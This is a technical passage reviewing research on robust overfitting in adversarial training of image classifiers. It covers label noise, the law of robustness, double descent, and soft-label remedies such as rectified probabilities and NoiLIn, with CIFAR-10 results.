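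Weight smoothing can be done without identifying hard examples. Adversarial weight perturbation, introduced in 2020, first perturbs the inputs and then the network's weights, both in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the update at the perturbed weights and applies it to the original ones. This favours weights that tolerate small changes, for which PAC-Bayes bounds are smaller. The minimum-loss method of Yu and colleagues does the same but computes the weight perturbation only from examples whose loss is below the method's minimum.

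S2O, the correlation penalty of Jin and colleagues, improved plain TRADES. When weight perturbation was already in use, adding S2O slightly reduced AutoAttack accuracy on the WideResNet but raised accuracy from 51.7% to 52.4% on a ResNet-18.

Their tests with different penalty strengths also show that a smaller gap between training and test PGD accuracy does not always mean a more robust network. Without the penalty, a ResNet-18 had a gap of 9.56 points and an AutoAttack accuracy of 47.1%. A weak penalty reduced the gap to 8.17 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy to 48.5%. A penalty six times stronger reduced the gap to 5.12 points, but AutoAttack accuracy fell to 46.5%, lower than with no penalty. Past a certain strength, the penalty narrowed the gap mainly by making the network worse on its training data.

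### Why more data helps

Extra training images have produced larger gains than reweighting. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a WideResNet for five epochs, drawing half of each batch from 500,000 additional photographs. This raised its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.01% to 55.49%. Accuracy reached 56.99% when they also gave hard examples lower weights and penalized differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. On SVHN, with about 530,000 additional images and a budget of 0.02, accuracy rose from 67.77% to 72.18% with the extra data alone and to 73.35% with the weights and penalty added.

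Artificial images also work as training data. Jin and colleagues list two WideResNet-28-10 models, from 2021 and 2022, that reached 60.7% and 61.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one million images generated by a diffusion model. The best model in the list without generated images, a much larger network from 2020, reached 57.2%. Fine-tuning the 2022 model with S2O raised its accuracy to 61.4%. The networks and training procedures differ, so these scores show how the methods developed but do not isolate the effect of the data.

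The benefit of extra data need not contradict the law of robustness, whose lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order τ√(nd/p). This bound rises with the number of examples n if τ, the distance between the training loss and the noise level, stays the same. But a larger training set is harder for a network of fixed size to fit, so τ usually falls.

Suppose training starts with 50,000 images, 10% flipped labels and a squared training loss of 0.10. The noise level is 0.36, so τ, the gap between the two, is 0.26. Adding a million images with the same noise multiplies n by 21 and √n by about 4.6. If the training loss rises to 0.30, τ falls to 0.06 and the bound is about the same as before. If the loss rises further, the bound falls, and above 0.36 the law gives no bound. The law predicts that more data will make the network steeper only if the network fits the larger set nearly as closely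 as the smaller one.

Fine-tuning makes such a close fit less likely because the network trains on each extra image only a few times, between one and five in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. They limited fine-tuning to five epochs because robust accuracy began to fall after that. Extra data therefore delays robust overfitting but does not rule it out.

The extra labels may also be less noisy in the sense that matters for the law. For CIFAR-10, another classifier labeled the additional photographs. It can be wrong, but it always gives the same image the same label, so the conditional label variance σ² of these labels is zero and a network can fit them without fitting random noise. The labels of the original 50,000 images are as noisy as before, and the lower bound these images impose through Corollary 8 depends on their number and training loss, not on how many other images the training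 set contains.

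## Experiments on label noise in adversarial training

Adversarial training may create label noise even when every label in the dataset is correct. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, point out that a perturbed image keeps the label of the original. If the perturbation makes a truck look slightly more like a car, the label "truck" describes the image less accurately. They call this mismatch implicit label noise and argue that fitting this noise causes robust overfitting.

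### The mismatch between true and inherited labels

The true label distribution P(y | x) gives the probability that input x has label y. Dong, Liu and Shang use the total variation distance to measure how far an attack shifts this distribution. The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If the probability of "truck" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and that of "car" rises by the same amount, the distance is 0.10.

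They start with an ideal attacker who knows the true probabilities and moves x by ε in the direction that lowers the probability of its label fastest. The steeper P is at x, the larger the shift. P is flat wherever the label is certain. An input with an uncertain label must lie some distance from any such point, and if P curves enough along the way, it is steep by the time it reaches x. This gives a lower bound on the shift. For ℓ2 attacks, Theorem 4.3 states that with probability at least 1 − δ

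share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − Q) · H_min/L* − (ε²/4) · H_max − √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Here Q, the data quality, is the average true probability of the training labels before the attack. H_min and H_max are the smallest and largest curvature of P, and L* is the Lipschitz constant of P, which is a property of the data, not the trained model. A label counts as wrong if it differs from the perturbed image's true label, which is itself random. For small budgets, the bound grows in proportion to ε and to 1 − Q, so larger budgets and more ambiguous images should produce more noise.

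The bound is probably zero for photographs, because P must curve by at least H_min in every direction of pixel space, and an image's label surely does not depend on every direction. The proof also needs this curvature all the way to the nearest input with a certain label, but the theorem assumes it only within ε of x.

A second theorem covers attacks on a trained network, whose predictions only approximate the true probabilities. The theorem's allowance for sampling error grows with the number of small groups needed to cover the training images. If every CIFAR-10 image forms its own group, the allowance is almost 10 at 95% confidence, while a share of labels cannot exceed 1. The allowance falls below 1 only if the images fit into about 500 groups or fewer.

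The true label distribution of a perturbed photograph is also unclear. Perturbations within a budget of 8/255 rarely change what people see, so if people decide the label, the distribution hardly changes. Dong, Liu and Shang cite earlier work to argue that perturbations distort the meaning of an image, but the distortion mostly affects features that networks use and people do not notice.

### From shifted probabilities to the Lipschitz bound

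If implicit label noise raises the label variance σ², the perturbation budget could affect the lower bound on a model's Lipschitz constant L. Take two classes with labels +1 and −1, and suppose the true probability of an example's label is 0.95. The average label then has magnitude 0.9, and the variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If an attack lowers the probability to 0.85, the magnitude falls to 0.7 and the variance rises to 0.51. With a training loss of C = 0.10, τ = σ² − C would rise from 0.09 to 0.41, and the lower bound on L from the law of robustness would be about 4.6 times as large. This increase would be much larger than the function h allows in Theorem 7 of Liu and colleagues.

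None of the laws of robustness described above proves this, because they all measure σ² at unperturbed inputs. Dong, Liu and Shang do not prove it either, because they bound the share of wrong labels, not the variance or the slope of the trained model.

The law of robustness is hard to apply to label noise in adversarial training because the σ² in the law is the variance of the training labels, and the attack doesn't change those labels. Dong, Liu and Shang give the example of many copies of one input, all correctly labelled. The attack moves every copy to a point where the true probability of that label is 0.9, so by their definition about 10% of the labels are now wrong. But the training labels are still all the same, so a constant function fits them. The labels are biased but have no variance, so the law gives no bound.

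Label variance can appear when an attack moves examples from different classes to the same place. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line and the probability of the label +1 rises from left to right along a logistic curve. The attack moves examples labelled +1 to the left by ε and examples labelled −1 to the right by ε. Consider a point where the probability of +1 was 0.95 before the attack, and let ε be its distance from the point where the probability was 0.85. The attack lowers the share of +1 labels at this point from 95% to about 87% and raises the label variance from 0.19 to 0.46.

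When inputs are far apart, the same attack has the opposite effect. If one isolated input occurs with both labels, the attack moves the +1 copies left and the −1 copies right, so the new position determines the label and the variance falls to zero. Photographs are sparse in pixel space, and it is not obvious which of these two models describes them better.

The budget ε has a more direct effect on the robust generalisation gap, which is at least σ² − C at any budget. Replacing σ² with the lowest robust loss that any predictor can reach on fresh data gives a sharper bound. This minimum equals σ² at ε = 0 and never decreases as ε grows, so for a fixed C the lower bound on the gap can grow with the budget.

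### Tests without known label distributions

Nobody knows the true label distributions of CIFAR-10 images, so Dong, Liu and Shang tested consequences of their account. They perturbed 5,000 training images once, using an adversarially trained network to compute the attack, and trained a new network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. The new network clearly overfitted when ε was 16/255, whereas a network trained on unperturbed images did not. Overfitting therefore does not require an attack that adapts to the network during training.

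As a control, they added Gaussian noise to the images instead. The network did not overfit, even with noise of size 80/255, which was chosen to bring test error to a similar level. They reason that random noise leaves the true label distribution unchanged, but this is doubtful at this strength, because heavy noise makes some photographs harder to recognise and their labels less certain. The control does show that directed perturbations do harm that random ones do not. The reason may be mismatched labels, or the attack may add patterns typical of other classes, from which the new network learns misleading associations.

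The two remaining tests varied ε and data quality in adversarial training. Robust overfitting disappeared when either ε was small or the training images were of high quality. Dong, Liu and Shang estimated quality as the average probability that several adversarially trained networks gave to the correct class. Like the difficulty ranking of Liu and colleagues, this measure cannot distinguish ambiguous labels from unusual images.

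### Double descent over training epochs

In double descent over epochs, test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. Researchers had seen it in ordinary training, often only after adding a lot of label noise. Rice and colleagues considered robust overfitting a separate phenomenon because their robust test error kept rising. Dong, Liu and Shang suspected that earlier runs had been too short to show the second fall.

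The experiments used networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD and a fixed learning rate. In WRN-28-5, a 28-layer network with five times the standard width and about 9 million parameters, robust test error rose as usual but began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network, it fell, then rose and did not fall again. In a small network, it fell throughout. Network size has the same effect in ordinary training with noisy labels.

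The second descent also appeared with learning rates that followed a cosine curve or rose and then fell linearly. It did not appear within 1,000 epochs when the rate dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 500, perhaps because the rate was too low by then. This may be why the usual 200-epoch schedule shows only the rise. Early stopping is still better unless the second descent goes below the first minimum.

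Similar curves are some evidence that label noise is the cause, but anything that makes the trained network depend strongly on the particular training sample could produce the same pattern. The Lipschitz explanation also cannot account for the second descent, when robust test error improves again, because the lower bound on L can only rise as the training loss falls. At most, the bound could explain the earlier rise in robust test error.

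### Random labels, PGD training and TRADES

Completely random labels are an extreme test of memorisation, because an image then contains no information about its label. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label and trained a WRN-28-10 with ε = 8/255. They compared ordinary PGD training with TRADES, which minimises

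ℓ( f(x), y ) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ).

The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second penalises the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities for the clean and perturbed images, and does not use the label. They set β to 6.

With the correct labels, both methods reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set. With random labels, TRADES still did, while PGD training failed to converge. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the perturbation budget did not help. The result was the same on other datasets.

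The network clearly had enough capacity, so PGD training's failure to fit random labels must come from optimisation. In roughly the first 25 epochs, TRADES learned the random labels of the clean images without becoming robust, and only then learned to keep its predictions constant under attack. PGD training has to do both at once. Its gradient also changes abruptly with the parameters, because the worst perturbation can jump. Dong, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on this change with the same extra term, 2Mε, that Xiao and colleagues used in their stability analysis. When Dong, Xu and colleagues started with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the PGD loss, training on random labels succeeded.

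If a network fails to converge, its training error never falls below the noise level, so the law of robustness does not require the network to be steep. Whether noisier labels make a network steeper therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of training loss.

A method's ability to memorise noise does not predict how severe its robust overfitting is. TRADES can memorise random labels and PGD training cannot, yet TRADES overfits less when trained on correct labels. In the experiments of Dong, Liu and Shang, AutoAttack accuracy fell by 2.97 points between the best and last checkpoints for TRADES, compared with 5.93 for PGD training.

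Dong, Xu and colleagues also compared several complexity measures with the robust generalisation gap, including the product of the layers' spectral norms divided by the margin. This measure was lower for some networks trained on random labels than for networks trained on correct ones. That does not contradict the law of robustness, because the product is only an upper bound on L, but it does make the product a poor indicator of how much noise a network has memorised. The flatness of the loss as the weights change was a more reliable measure.

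When some of the labels were random, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the noise rate, until the rate was too high for training to converge. This is direct evidence that memorising noise widens the gap, but random labels on clear photographs are a much cruder form of noise than implicit label noise.

### Softer labels and relabelling

If inherited labels are too certain for perturbed images, less certain labels should reduce robust overfitting. Several methods produce such labels from a network's predictions.

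Dong, Liu and Shang replace each label with a rectified model probability. They train a network adversarially, take its class probabilities for the perturbed image, and flatten them by dividing the class scores by a temperature T. The new label is a weighted average of these probabilities, with weight λ, and the original label, with weight 1 − λ. They choose T and λ to minimise cross-entropy on perturbed images held out from training, which gives T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8 for CIFAR-10. They then train a second network on the new labels.

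Their theorem on temperature guarantees that some T does not increase the distance from the true label distribution. This is trivial as stated, since T = 1 changes nothing. The proof gives the more useful result that if the network classifies a perturbed image correctly, some T brings the network's predicted probabilities at least as close to the true distribution as the original label is.

Dong, Xu and colleagues keep the original labels but use temporal ensembling, which penalizes predictions that differ from a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. This keeps confidence low on images that the network has not learned by the time the learning rate falls. Self-adaptive training, an older method, uses a similar running average as the training label. Self-guided label refinement, presented at CVPR in 2024, also takes softer labels from the network instead of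 a separate teacher.

The next table shows AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Distillation trains a network to match the output probabilities of another network, the teacher. Label smoothing moves the same share of the probability from the labelled class to the others for every image. Co-teaching trains two networks, each on examples that the other has selected as probably correctly labelled. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method of the same name, which randomly changes labels.

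| Experiment | Method | Best | Last | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | Plain PGD training | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |
| | Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 |
| | Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% | 0.48 |
| | Distillation with averaged weights | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.59 |
| | Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |
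| Dong, Liu and Shang | Plain PGD training | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| | Distillation, T = 2 and λ = 0.5 | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| | Rectified model probabilities | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Plain PGD training | 48.09% | 43.30% | 4.79 |
| | Label smoothing | 48.60% | 43.44% | 5.16 |
| | Label smoothing, varying amount | 48.68% | 45.23% | 3.45 |
| | NoiLIn | 48.74% | 47.93% | 0.81 |

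Methods that adjust the label separately for each image nearly remove robust overfitting, whereas label smoothing helps little. Rectified model probabilities also worked with other architectures and on CIFAR-100, where they reduced the drop in robust accuracy from 5.04 to 0.12 points.

A calculation shows why label smoothing might do so little. With two classes and a smoothing level of 10%, the targets become +0.8 and −0.8. If a network's outputs are also multiplied by 0.8, its squared error under attack is multiplied by 0.64 on every example. The best network for the smoothed labels is therefore the best network for the original labels with its outputs scaled down, and it has the same decision boundary and the same robust error. Its training loss against the original labels is higher, so τ is smaller, which shows that a smaller τ does not by itself make a network more robust. The calculation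 is exact only for squared error, but the experiments with cross-entropy are consistent with it.

The success of rectified probabilities is good evidence that the original labels are too confident, but not that the true label distribution has shifted. The held-out images used to choose T and λ also keep the labels they had before they were perturbed, so the procedure finds labels whose confidence matches the network's accuracy on new attacked images. If a network often fails on perturbed trucks that any person would recognise, the procedure will soften their labels even though "truck" is still correct.

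### Label noise as a remedy

Zhang, Xu and colleagues reduced robust overfitting by adding label noise. In each training step, they changed a random share of the labels and used the changed labels in the attack, the weight update, or both. When only the attack used them, robustness fell. The attack then moved images away from classes they did not belong to, so the resulting images were not adversarial and resembled clean ones. When only the weight update used the changed labels, robust overfitting decreased. Using them for both worked about as well.

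NoiLIn changes labels both when generating adversarial examples and when training on them, and it chooses the changes anew in every epoch. It starts by changing 5% of the labels and raises this share by a tenth whenever robust accuracy on held-out images declines, up to 60%. On a wide 32-layer ResNet, it reduced the drop in AutoAttack accuracy from 5.77 to 1.88 points, about the same as temporal ensembling. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues added it to TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 86.7%, while robust accuracy hardly changed.

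Label noise can both cause and remedy robust overfitting because a network can memorise a wrong label only if the label stays the same. A network eventually learns to classify a truck as a frog if the truck is labelled "frog" in every epoch, but not if the label changes from "frog" in one epoch to "ship" in the next. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested NoiLIn on training sets in which up to half of the labels were permanently wrong, and it improved on plain adversarial training at every noise level.

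New label changes also keep the training loss high. If 40% of the labels change at random to one of the other nine classes, no network can have an average cross-entropy below about 1.55 on a newly drawn set of labels. This is close to the minimum loss of 1.5 that Yu and colleagues imposed on individual examples.

However, this floor cannot be the whole explanation. For a given perturbed image, the average loss over random label changes equals the loss under label smoothing of the same strength, so the two methods have the same floor and, on average, the same gradient. Yet when Zhang, Xu and colleagues varied the amount of smoothing on the same schedule as NoiLIn's label changes, accuracy still fell by 3.45 points, compared with 0.81 for NoiLIn. The benefit seems to come largely from the randomness of the updates. The researchers suggest that the changing labels act like more varied training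 data, but acknowledge that they cannot give an explicit explanation.

### Other explanations for the benefit of soft labels

Two recent papers explain the benefit of soft labels without appealing to implicit label noise. In one, Wei and colleagues argue that a teacher's labels help a network keep the features that several classes share, because these labels give the other classes some probability. In their distillation experiments, the network relied on shared features almost equally at the best and last checkpoints, unlike in plain adversarial training.

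Lee and Chung instead attribute the benefit to the teacher's uncertainty about images that the student network cannot learn to classify robustly. To find these images, they trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods, and selected the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified under attack at their most robust checkpoints. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. As they increased the share of these images in the training set, up to 20%, robust overfitting got worse under plain adversarial training, but a suitable teacher prevented this.

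They then compared two teachers across five distillation methods. One was very confident about the unlearnable images, with an average entropy of 0.059. The other had an average entropy of 1.882, not far below the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. Students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy late in training, while students of the uncertain teacher lost 0.53. The confident teacher was more robust, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 66.1% against 57.7%. The teachers also differed in size and training data, but across 19 public models, higher entropy on unlearnable images was associated with more robust students.

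Lee and Chung support this with a theorem about a two-layer network and images made of a signal patch and noise patches. Some images contain a signal that the student cannot represent. With ordinary labels or a confident teacher, the student memorises the noise patches of at least one such image, and its robust error on new, learnable images is close to 50% or higher. With an uncertain teacher, the error approaches zero. All the labels in this model are correct. The attack during training changes only the signal patch, but the attack at test time may also change the noise patches, so the student is never trained against the perturbations that cause its errors at test time.

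This account is close to the label-noise account. If a network cannot represent the feature that determines a label, the label is effectively random to that network. The network's lowest possible loss on new data is then above σ², even if σ² is zero. Von Berg and colleagues already use the lowest error within a set of classifiers as the noise level in their law of robustness. On this view, the number of "noisy" labels depends on the network as well as the data, which would explain why larger networks have fewer unlearnable images.

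Experiments with soft labels have not separated these explanations, because the images that useful soft labels give less confidence to are usually ambiguous, unusual and hard to learn at the same time. Data with known label distributions would allow a better test. Dong, Liu and Shang made such a dataset by blending each CIFAR-10 image with an image from another class and keeping only the first image's label, although they used it to study how to choose T and λ. One could vary the blending proportions, then adversarially train one network with the true proportions as labels and another with the same proportions shuffled among images that blend the same two classes. Both sets of labels would limit confidence equally on average, but only the first would match the images. If implicit label noise causes robust overfitting, the first network should overfit much less than the second.
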